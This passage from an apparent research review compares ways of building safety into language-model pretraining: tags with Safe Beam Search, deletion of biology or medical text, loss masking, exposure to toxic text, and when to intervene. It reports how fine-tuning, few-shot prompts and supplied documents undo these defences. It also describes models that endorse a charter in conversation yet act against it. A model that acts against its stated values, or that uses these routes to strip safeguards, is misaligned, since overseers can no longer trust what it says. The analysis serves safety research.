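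The look-ahead requires a run of the model for every candidate, although Maini and colleagues call it "lightweight". With 10 beams and, say, 10 extensions each, it needs 100 runs per output token, compared with 10 for plain beam search and one for ordinary sampling. Hardware can process many candidates at the same time, and the search can reuse the runs for the candidates it keeps, but the runs for discarded candidates are wasted.

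To use less compute, the software could keep 20 beams, read each beam's tag probability from the run that the next step needs anyway, and then cut the number back to 10. That would take about 20 runs per token. But most candidates would be removed by likelihood before the tag probabilities were considered, so this variant might be less safe.

### Dropping half of everything

The rule in step 3 applies even when every candidate is harmless. In a recipe, the four candidates might have tag probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004. These differences are probably noise, yet the search would drop two candidates because of them. If the tag probabilities were pure noise, the search would drop the most likely candidate about half the time. This might only lead to a slightly worse word in an essay, but it could remove the correct digit in arithmetic.

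The paper's claim of no loss in performance is much weaker for the tagged system. The benchmark table has no row for tagged training or for Safe Beam Search. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they wouldn't reveal damage from changing how the model generates text. A fair test would have the tagged model write out solutions to mathematics problems with Safe Beam Search turned on.

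A threshold would leave harmless text alone. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) apply one to a similar predicted token in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. They fine-tune existing chat models to predict a red flag token at every position up to a randomly chosen point in a harmful answer, with penalties that keep the rest of the model's writing close to the original. The service then flags an answer when the token's probability passes a set level, which is 0.001 for two of their three models and 0.01 for the third.

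This can stop an answer even when every possible continuation is harmful, which a relative ranking can't do, but someone has to choose the level for each model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained only on single exchanges, yet in longer conversations the flag's probability stayed low during harmless turns and rose sharply at harmful content. A different training rule may therefore avoid the slow decay that random tagging would cause. Like Safe Beam Search, their method assumes that the developer runs the model, since anyone who has the weights can ignore the flag.

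A model can also learn to state safety verdicts as it writes, as in *Beyond Safe Data* by Li and colleagues. For training on real web text, a small classifier adds a verdict after every segment of up to about 100 words. An unsafe verdict also names the type of harm and is followed by an end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there. In instruction tuning, each answer begins with a verdict on the user's prompt, so the model can flag an unsafe prompt before it starts answering. The method doesn't need beam search. However, up to about 100 words of harmful text can appear between verdicts unless the service holds them back.

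Li and colleagues' models resisted attacks on the prompt and on the opening of the answer better than SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released. But the released SafeLM was probably trained without tags, so the comparison probably doesn't test whether verdicts work better than tags. Its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, describes rewriting and refusal training but doesn't mention tags, and its file name lists only rephrasing, refusal and moral education. If so, Safe Beam Search on this model would rank candidates by the probability of a token the model never learned.

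## The case for deleting text, and whether a model must see bad examples

Unlike Safe Beam Search and the red flag token, deletion works no matter who runs the model. If a model was never trained on text about how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a clever prompt can't extract that information, and an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

Deletion has given its best results when the filter removed one technical subject. It did less well in some earlier experiments, where the filters removed abuse, personal details or harmful text of every kind. In Korbak and colleagues' tests, it came second to control tokens on toxicity and personal data. In Maini and colleagues' tests, training on safe text alone raised the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning from 38.8% to 43.8%.

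### Taking dangerous biology out of the corpus

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used Llama 3.3 70B to help compile a list of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses", from 24,453 biology documents. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the web text and 9% of a smaller, more specialized mix used at the end of training. A weaker version kept flagged documents in that final mix if a classifier labeled them harmless.

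The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but about half the documents it flagged were harmless. Deleting so much text did little visible damage. With the weaker filter, the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three tests of reading and common sense rose slightly.

The researchers tested the models' remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing would score 25%. After the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored no better than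 chance and the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove.

The most important result for open-weight models came from retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology they had tried to remove. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that disrupts the network's processing of harmful examples. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing biology.

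Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but argue that good data would be harder to obtain than computing time, since building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000. Their argument is plausible for unpublished know-how but less convincing for anything in the open literature, because an attacker can search scientific papers by keyword as easily as a developer can.

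### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering, but all the defenses failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

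This is a serious limit for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the pages directly, so the model adds less. How much it adds depends on how much work remains after the search. A capable model might combine twenty papers into a plan that a novice could not have extracted from them.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could store sensitive biology information in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving vetted users.

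The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the biology documents with wrong names and numbers, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This didn't convincingly improve on deletion alone, and the models' scores went up on some tests. One explanation they offer is that the biology-like text helped the models guess.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

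Document filters delete a lot of useful text along with their target. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) includes a web page about growing vegetables without soil that mentions salmonella once. Their method would remove the few words about foodborne illness and keep the rest.

The researchers chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. To label tokens, they used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that people can describe. About 600 of the features concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labeled medical. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole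 corpus.

*Loss masking* leaves the marked medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* masks the loss too, but replaces each marked token with a placeholder so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering was more effective in larger models. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

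The researchers got the figure of 7,000 by reading the filtered model's loss off a curve fitted to ordinary models of different sizes. With the usual training recipe, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a model with 61 million weights needs about 1/870 of the compute of the largest. If that was the smallest ordinary model, a 7,000-fold slowdown lies well beyond the measured part of the curve. The exact number could be quite wrong, but the gap between removing tokens and removing documents is far too large to be an artifact of the fit.

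Other tests also showed that the filtered models had little medical knowledge. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, with no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. When the researchers asked common health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave correct answers ten to twenty times less often than the ordinary model. They still answered, but one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another linked dry lips to cancer. Such answers are a hazard of their own, so the developer also has to teach the model to decline these questions.

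### Teaching refusal on a subject the model never studied

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. This could be difficult for a model that knows nothing about health, because it might not recognize the subject. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many new health questions as the ordinary model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The model trained with loss masking did slightly worse than the ordinary model, and the one trained on filtered documents refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

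Their explanation is that the task only requires the model to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A question about catheters is unfamiliar to a model that has never seen the word in use. The same mechanism limits a developer's control over which topics the model refuses. Linear probes on the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to train such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

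Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. With removal, this took about 13 times as many tokens as with RMU, a leading method for unlearning a subject after pretraining. Loss masking took about three times as many tokens as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over post-training, but they tracked answers to questions over a fixed number of steps, while Rathi and Radford trained until performance on medical text fully recovered. The comparison suggests that developers shouldn't quote "ten times more resistant" as a general property of filtering.

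Deletion can also be combined with more aggressive suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains a model on a filtered corpus but interleaves steps of *gradient ascent*, which adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a DETER model with a billion weights needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also raises the loss on the text meant to be kept, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

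All of this evidence comes from models with 6.9 billion weights or fewer. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### What developers delete in practice

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none detailed precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, is somewhat more specific. Beam is Reflection's open-weight model, with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed sexual content, personal data and, for safety reasons, duplicates. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models.

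An open-weight developer with a very large budget has not yet adopted the kind of filter with the best evidence behind it. Beam scored 37.9% on 96 difficult biology research questions, where 14% already exceeds the average for biologists with doctorates, and it refused less than 5% of the time. These questions test advanced biology in general, so the score doesn't show that Beam can help anyone build a weapon.

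Reflection rates the biological risk as limited, which in its framework means no material increase over comparable open-weight models. That standard gives a developer little reason to delete information that its competitors' models already contain. Beam's safety behavior comes mostly from post-training, first on examples of reasoned refusals and then with reinforcement learning that penalizes both harmful answers and needless refusals. Retraining removes these safeguards more easily than any others.

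### Reading risky text without learning to write it

Loss masking was a weak way to remove medical knowledge, but it may work better for abusive text, because a developer usually wants the model to understand abuse. For example, a moderation tool has to recognize insults. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*.

Their method, SLUNG, gives each token a label $l_i$, which is 1 if a classifier considers the text risky and 0 otherwise. The model then minimizes

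$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \Big[(1-l_i)\,\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; l_i\, f(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

Safe tokens get the ordinary loss. For risky tokens, the masked version sets $f = 0$, and the unlikelihood version uses $f = \log(1 - p(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which pushes their probability down. On the Mill Bridge page, the masked version would never train the model to write "brainless parasite", but it would train the model to write the next sentence, about the public meeting, with the insult in its context. To the extent that the insult helps predict what follows, the model has to learn to interpret it.

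Wang and colleagues resumed the training of OLMo 1B, an open model whose corpus had already gone through a toxicity filter, for its last 4 billion tokens. About 5% of that text now came from Reddit posts that fail the same filter. They compared five models:

- the original, which saw no Reddit text
- one trained normally on only the harmless sentences
- one trained normally on everything
- one with the loss masked on definitely and possibly toxic sentences
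- one with the unlikelihood penalty on definitely toxic sentences

The model trained normally on all the data generated the most toxic text. The original model generated the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxicity, which the researchers measured with probes on the models' internal activations. Both versions of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than the normally trained model and generated less of it. This ordering held after instruction tuning. The researchers trained a model three times with each method.

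The harmless sentences, which served as a control, did not improve recognition. This suggests that the model gained from seeing actual abuse and not just more informal writing.

As in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, the unlikelihood penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary language. Its perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked version (lower is better).

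The phrase "without increasing its generation" in the paper's abstract overstates the result a little. In a separate test with up to 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit text, masking still increased toxic writing, though much less than normal training did. The toxicity test also had the model choose the most likely token every time, which can hide a rise in less likely abuse. The models had almost finished pretraining before any of this text was introduced, so nobody knows how masking would work from the start.

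A second experiment shows why masking is the wrong way to keep secrets out of a model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model then produced a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after normal training. But it still gave fully correct answers to 21% of the questions, compared with 28% after normal training and 3.5% without any training on these facts. Someone worried about copyright might want a model that learns the facts and rarely gives the names. With a weapon recipe, the same result would be very dangerous if the mask covered only the obviously alarming words, because the model could still learn the rest.

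The control-token version of this compromise goes further by deliberately putting hazardous knowledge in the weights. Lee and colleagues train their model to give hazardous biology answers after a control token.

### The claim that exposure helps

Masking is based on the assumption that a model benefits from reading abuse but not from learning to write it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues drop the second half of that assumption, training on toxic text in the ordinary way and correcting the model afterwards.

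Their argument starts from how networks store concepts. A network often represents a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its internal values. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i}\, |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

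where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose a developer pushes the model one unit away from toxicity. If another feature, say informality, has an overlap of 0.8 with toxicity, the push also moves it by 0.8, and the model becomes stiff as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is much smaller.

In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell to about the average. By analogy, a corpus with hardly any abusive text should leave a model with an entangled representation of toxicity that is hard to correct without side effects.

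The larger test used Olmo-1B models, each trained on the same amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each level. Probes detected toxicity more accurately on the 25% model than on the clean model, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on average. The improvement was clearest in the parts of the network where probes were most accurate, which are the parts steering uses.

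Li and colleagues steered each model at one of three strengths by shifting the values in 30 of its *attention heads*, components that pass information between positions in the text. Without steering, output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text.

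### Steering compared with labels and post-training

The paper compares the 10% model with several alternatives. Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100. The prompts come from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the last column shows the loss on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining text | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
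| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Clean | Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Not stated | MEDA label | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
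| Not stated | INST label | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Direct preference optimization | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

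Weak steering of the 4chan model is the most attractive option. It beats both labels on both sets of prompts and harms language modelling less. Strong steering achieves a score of 2.6 but severely damages language modelling. At a loss of 3.23, the model is in effect choosing among almost twice as many plausible next tokens as the clean model.

Steered models are easier to compare at equal loss. On ToxiGen, at a loss of 2.85, the 4chan model's toxicity score is 8, compared with about 21 for the clean model, interpolated from its results. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage is about four points at a loss of 2.65 and almost nothing at 2.85. The researchers also used ToxiGen to train the probes that detect toxicity inside the network. If those probes guided the steering, ToxiGen is the more favorable test, and the benefit on other tests may be modest.

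The preference training results support the exposure claim better. Preference training barely reduced toxicity after clean pretraining, but after pretraining with 10% 4chan text, it cut the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0 at almost the same loss. Developers routinely use preference training, so this result is probably more relevant to them than the steering results. Instruction tuning gained very little from the toxic text.

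The comparison with MEDA and INST is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify their training corpus. It was probably the clean one, since the paper's table lists them among methods applied to clean data, and Li and colleagues describe the labelling approach as one that doesn't add toxic text. If so, there was almost no toxic text to label, because C4's makers had already removed much of it.

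INST's results would fit this. Its label hardly changed the score on RealToxicityPrompts, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues had cut toxicity probability on the same prompts by 61% on average with a corpus that was 4% toxic. The two measures differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The table therefore doesn't show whether labels or steering make better use of toxic text. It has no row for a model trained with labels on C4 and 4chan together.

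Li and colleagues also attacked their models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced this to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests, the 7.5-point difference between the steered models is only about one and a half standard errors. Steering also damaged the 4chan model more, and a model that writes worse in general may give fewer usable harmful answers for that reason alone.

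### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Deleting text works for *knowledge*, meaning precise facts that come from a small part of the corpus, but much less well for *dispositions*, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests, which don't require precise facts.

They tested the second half on two of Maini and colleagues' models with 1.7 billion weights, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering made the model only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but considerably easier to attack with *few-shot prompts*, which show the model several examples of harmful compliance before making a new request. The models are small, but these results differ sharply from the biology results.

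The amount of information an attacker must supply may explain much of this. Filtering a biology model's training data no longer protects against misuse once the missing passage is in the prompt, and an insult is a very short passage. "Brainless" and "parasite" both appear in ordinary text, such as articles about jellyfish and tapeworms. A model that has never seen them used as abuse can pick up the pattern from three examples, which would not be enough to convey a laboratory protocol that runs to many pages and depends on exact quantities.

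This also helps explain the disagreement about refusal training. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model trained without medical text can recognize the subject by its unfamiliar words. Abusive text uses mostly common words, so a model that has seen no examples of it lacks that clue. This may make it harder to teach the model what to avoid, which would fit Li and colleagues' results with preference training and the poor performance of models trained only on safe text.

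The distinction has limits, because deletion does reduce a disposition in the base model. NVIDIA's filters cut toxicity probability by 17% to 37%, depending on the model and the threshold. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), cleaning the corpus before training also made models substantially less toxic with almost no loss of performance on other tasks, although the cleaned text lost some of its sarcasm and emotional force. It is still disputed whether this advantage lasts after post-training and under attack.

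Deleting text also can't remove all knowledge. It protects a secret only if the rest of the corpus doesn't imply it, as the side-effect warnings did in *Beyond Safe Data*. Some harms depend on both knowledge and disposition. Writing malware requires technical knowledge that every good programmer has, so a developer can't delete that knowledge and has to work on the model's disposition. For dispositions that post-training might miss, Tice and colleagues would still filter out especially harmful examples of AI behavior, even though adding good examples worked better in their tests.

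For toxicity, the open question is whether a model has to learn to write abuse or only has to read it. An experiment could answer this by taking a corpus that is 10% toxic posts and otherwise clean, and treating those posts in five ways: replacing them with civil posts from the same forum, leaving them as they are, labeling each sentence, masking their loss, or rewriting them. Every model would then go through the same preference training, and blinded raters would score the output. The researchers would need several pretraining runs for each treatment, and would compare models at equal loss on ordinary text, before and after few-shot attacks and fine-tuning.

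If the masked model ended up as civil as the one trained normally on the posts, there would be no reason to teach a model to write abuse. If the model trained on civil forum posts matched them both, there would be no need to show a model abuse at all, and developers could delete it.

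## Whether to intervene during pretraining or afterwards

The main advantage of post-training is that it is easier to redo. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, and each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. If the classifier used for such a run mislabels medical text, or the developer changes which requests the model should refuse, the developer has to pretrain again. Correcting a faulty post-training dataset costs far less, and a team can try many versions of it on the same base model.

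Post-training also works, at least when a model is first released. After instruction tuning by Maini and colleagues, the standard model gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of direct requests, compared with 0.7% for the safety-pretrained model. Few developers would rebuild a corpus for a difference of 0.9 percentage points. The case for intervening during pretraining therefore depends on how the models behave after further training, or in situations that the post-training data didn't cover.

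### Marking from the start or from halfway

Korbak and colleagues tested late marking on two plain-imitation models taken from partway through training, one after 1.66 billion tokens (half of the total) and the other after 2.97 billion. They switched each model to control tokens or one of the rival objectives for the remaining tokens. The late starters saw the same documents in the same order as the other models, and the researchers searched separately for a good learning rate and batch size for each objective.

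Marking throughout pretraining gave 0.0013 detected items of personal data per character. Marking only in the last 1.66 billion tokens gave 0.0018, and the shortest fine-tuning run gave 0.0023. Korbak and colleagues give the length of that run as 3.3 billion tokens, which is almost certainly a misprint, because that is the size of the entire training set and their design leaves about 300 million tokens for the run. They also describe marking throughout as two to three times as effective as this run, but the printed scores differ by a factor of 1.8.

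They found a significant gap for toxicity too, but make no such claim for code style.

The models that received the intervention only after pretraining had much more fine-tuning than is typical. It made up 50% and about 10% of all their training, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% in the instruction-tuning projects that Korbak and colleagues cite. With a typical amount of fine-tuning, the gap between these models and those that received the intervention during pretraining might well be wider.

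A model that starts late also sees fewer labels. Labelling throughout training supplied 3.32 billion labelled tokens, about 11 times as many as the shortest run. The scores would fall in the same order if only the number of labels mattered, not their timing. Korbak and colleagues also tie alignment to the quantity of feedback. Their experiment is good evidence that a short correction can't match a long one, but it provides little evidence on whether the long one has to come first.

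They also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which was then the standard way to learn from preferences, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The model's small size, 124 million weights, may explain that result, since much larger models were already responding well to the method. Either way, the comparison omits the kind of post-training that developers were using.

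### What benign fine-tuning brings back

Maini and colleagues' standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while their safety-pretrained one completed 29%, or 11% with Safe Beam Search. Safety tuning masked this difference, but it reappeared after benign fine-tuning, when the rates were 38.8%, 23.0% and 8.3%, respectively.

These final rates are similar to the base models' rates. The standard model returned to almost nine tenths of its original rate and the safety-pretrained model to about four fifths, or roughly three quarters with the search. Part of the resemblance may be coincidence, because the base models were given unfinished texts and the later models direct requests. Still, one would expect similar rates if a little unrelated training removes the refusals and exposes the models' underlying habits.

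If so, safety pretraining didn't make the refusals themselves much harder to remove. Under ordinary sampling, the safety-pretrained model went from 0.7% to 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with Maini and colleagues' description of a "marginal increase". It also lost most of its refusal training, but its underlying behavior was safer.

The timing of the harmfulness tag may explain only a small part of the difference in attack success between models tagged early and late. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model that learned the tag in pretraining and about 30% for the one that learned it only in instruction tuning. But the second model's pretraining also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral essays. When Maini and colleagues added those one at a time, without tags, the rate fell from 38.8% to 20.0%. Subtracting the same 18.8 points from 30% would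 leave about 11%, so perhaps three points of the gap come from the timing of the tag. Effects like these rarely add up so neatly, but the full gap between 8% and 30% clearly overstates the benefit of early tagging.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's own service, the company can also mix some of its safety data into the customer's dataset, a simple remedy that Maini and colleagues didn't test. Minder and colleagues restored refusals in all their models this way. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues mixed in only about 30 examples. A model that had learned to write safety verdicts only in post-training then kept its safety behaviour through benign fine-tuning about as well as one trained to write them throughout pretraining.

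Li and colleagues fine-tuned both models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model that learned verdicts late soon stopped writing them, while the attack success rate against the early learner stayed at 7%. The early learner also caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the late learner, but raised slightly more false alarms. However, in tests of models with up to 4 billion weights, the late learner improved quickly with size, so larger models may need less early practice.

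For the model that learned to refuse during pretraining, resistance to attacks depended heavily on the developer's control over fine-tuning and prompt format. Without that control, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time after benign fine-tuning and 80% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and choose the prompt format.

### When to start

If intervening early in training helps, a developer still has to decide how early to start. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They switched from safe-only text to a mixture that included Maini and colleagues' synthetic corpora at the beginning of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never. They ran the experiment with and without harmfulness tags and tested each model at three stages. This table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

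| Stage | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also strong | 0% |

For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues recommend starting interventions between 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining. That range is too wide for a model that customers will fine-tune, because the earlier starts gave the best results after fine-tuning.

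They suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it meets safety material, which it might otherwise reduce to shallow rules. They also expect longer exposure to tags to give Safe Beam Search more reliable tag probabilities. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested separately. Safe Beam Search did better with the delayed starts against optimized adversarial suffixes, which complicates the second idea.

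The linear probes separated safe from harmful text best in models trained with tags from the start. Without tags, starting early helped only slightly. The first and middle layers showed the same trend as the last, but with weaker separation. The probe results fit those for Safe Beam Search, which depends on the model recognizing harm. But the model with the clearest separation wasn't the safest under ordinary sampling, so recognizing harmful text and avoiding it are partly separate skills.

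Early intervention didn't visibly damage capability, and it made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

| Benchmark | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% | Never (safe-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12.7% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GSM8K | 7.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9% | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.7% | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
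| OpenBookQA | 42.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| PIQA | 76.6% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Winogrande | 58.8% | 58.7% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Average | 37.2% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

TriviaQA accounts for most of the difference in the averages. Without it, the 0% model would average 41.3% and the safe-only model 41.1%. The result from the 60% start doesn't fit the idea that rewriting saves facts, although the jump from 6.0% to 12.7% on TriviaQA seems to support it. The 60% model trained on the new mixture for its last 240 billion tokens and scored 5.8%, no better than the model that never saw it. If the rewritten pages were restoring lost facts, it should have recovered some by then.

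### Timing or quantity

The start time in this experiment also sets the amount of synthetic data. A model trains on 600 billion tokens of the new mixture if it switches at 0%, 480 billion if it switches at 20%, and 240 billion if it switches at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

That shows more synthetic text isn't always better, but there could still be a best amount. Too little might leave a model ignorant of harm, and too much might fill it with one small model's formulaic prose. If so, 480 billion tokens could be the best amount regardless of when the model reads them. All three models that switched also kept the new mixture until the end of training, so the study compares starting points but doesn't show whether the effects of early exposure last after the material stops. A direct test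 would put the same synthetic documents in the first, middle or last part of training.

Minder and colleagues came close to that by comparing a model trained on first-person reflections throughout pretraining with one trained on them only in mid-training, the final stretch of pretraining. The second model had already trained on the same web pages without reflections. In mid-training, it received those pages again as context and learned to predict only the reflections, so both models learned to predict exactly the same tokens.

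With 3 billion weights, the early model chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the late one, and it scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about its constitution. With 1.7 billion weights and a fifth of the training text, these gaps were only about 4 and 7 points. The researchers take this as a sign that small experiments understate the benefit of early training. They may be right, but two sizes with one run each can't establish a trend.

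On refusals, however, the late model withstood attacks at least as well as the early one at both sizes. Post-training also changed refusals much more easily than values. When Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, the first few percent cut attack success sharply, and going beyond 5% added little. Changing the share had little effect on results for the dilemmas or the constitution questions. Further training on chemistry weakened the models' values, but the early models kept their lead on values.

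Tice and colleagues found much less reason to start early. They added stories about well-behaved AI either throughout pretraining or in an extra stage at the end with one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, the model given stories throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time. The model given them only at the end did so 15.2% of the time, even though it was trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text. The late model also lost less capability, averaging 47% on seven benchmarks compared with 45% for the early model.

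The two studies' results may differ because the tests required different amounts of generalization. The stories closely resembled the test questions, and a model can probably learn from such similar material at any time. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less like anything in the reflections. Both results make sense if a model needs long exposure to learn broad values but not to learn specific choices. The late-training result would then be a poor guide to behavior outside the test, and OpenAI's weak results from late training on the same kind of stories support this.

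### How easily later training overrides earlier training

What a model learns before post-training is only useful if it survives post-training. To measure this, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a fictional world in which a model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading ships. The model can follow a seven-rule charter or simply choose the cheapest crew. The researchers mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter always meant choosing the cheapest crew.

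When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had determined a choice that the fine-tuning left open. But when 164 of the examples (2%, containing well under 100,000 tokens) showed a dispatcher ignoring the charter to save money, the model followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, the model could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

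Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of documents about the charter. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, these documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model was allowed to reason, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The fine-tuning examples had the same format as the test, which gave them a big advantage over general documents. The documents also came in mid-training, and a lesson repeated from the start of pretraining might hold up better. Still, real post-training data contains mistakes and mixed motives, and 2% is not an unusual level of contamination.

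Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, report a more durable effect. They start with a finished base model and a pool of harmful and ordinary requests. For each request, the model writes a structured note about the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then writes its reasoning and an answer, guided by a reference answer. A larger model discards poor attempts, and the base model trains on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

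For three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, this cut the average attack success rate from 25–34% to 5–8%. The models largely kept the improvement after instruction tuning without any safety data, and kept much of it under reinforcement learning that didn't reward safety. At every level of safety data in the later instruction tuning, they had lower attack success rates than baselines based on ordinary post-training, *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*.

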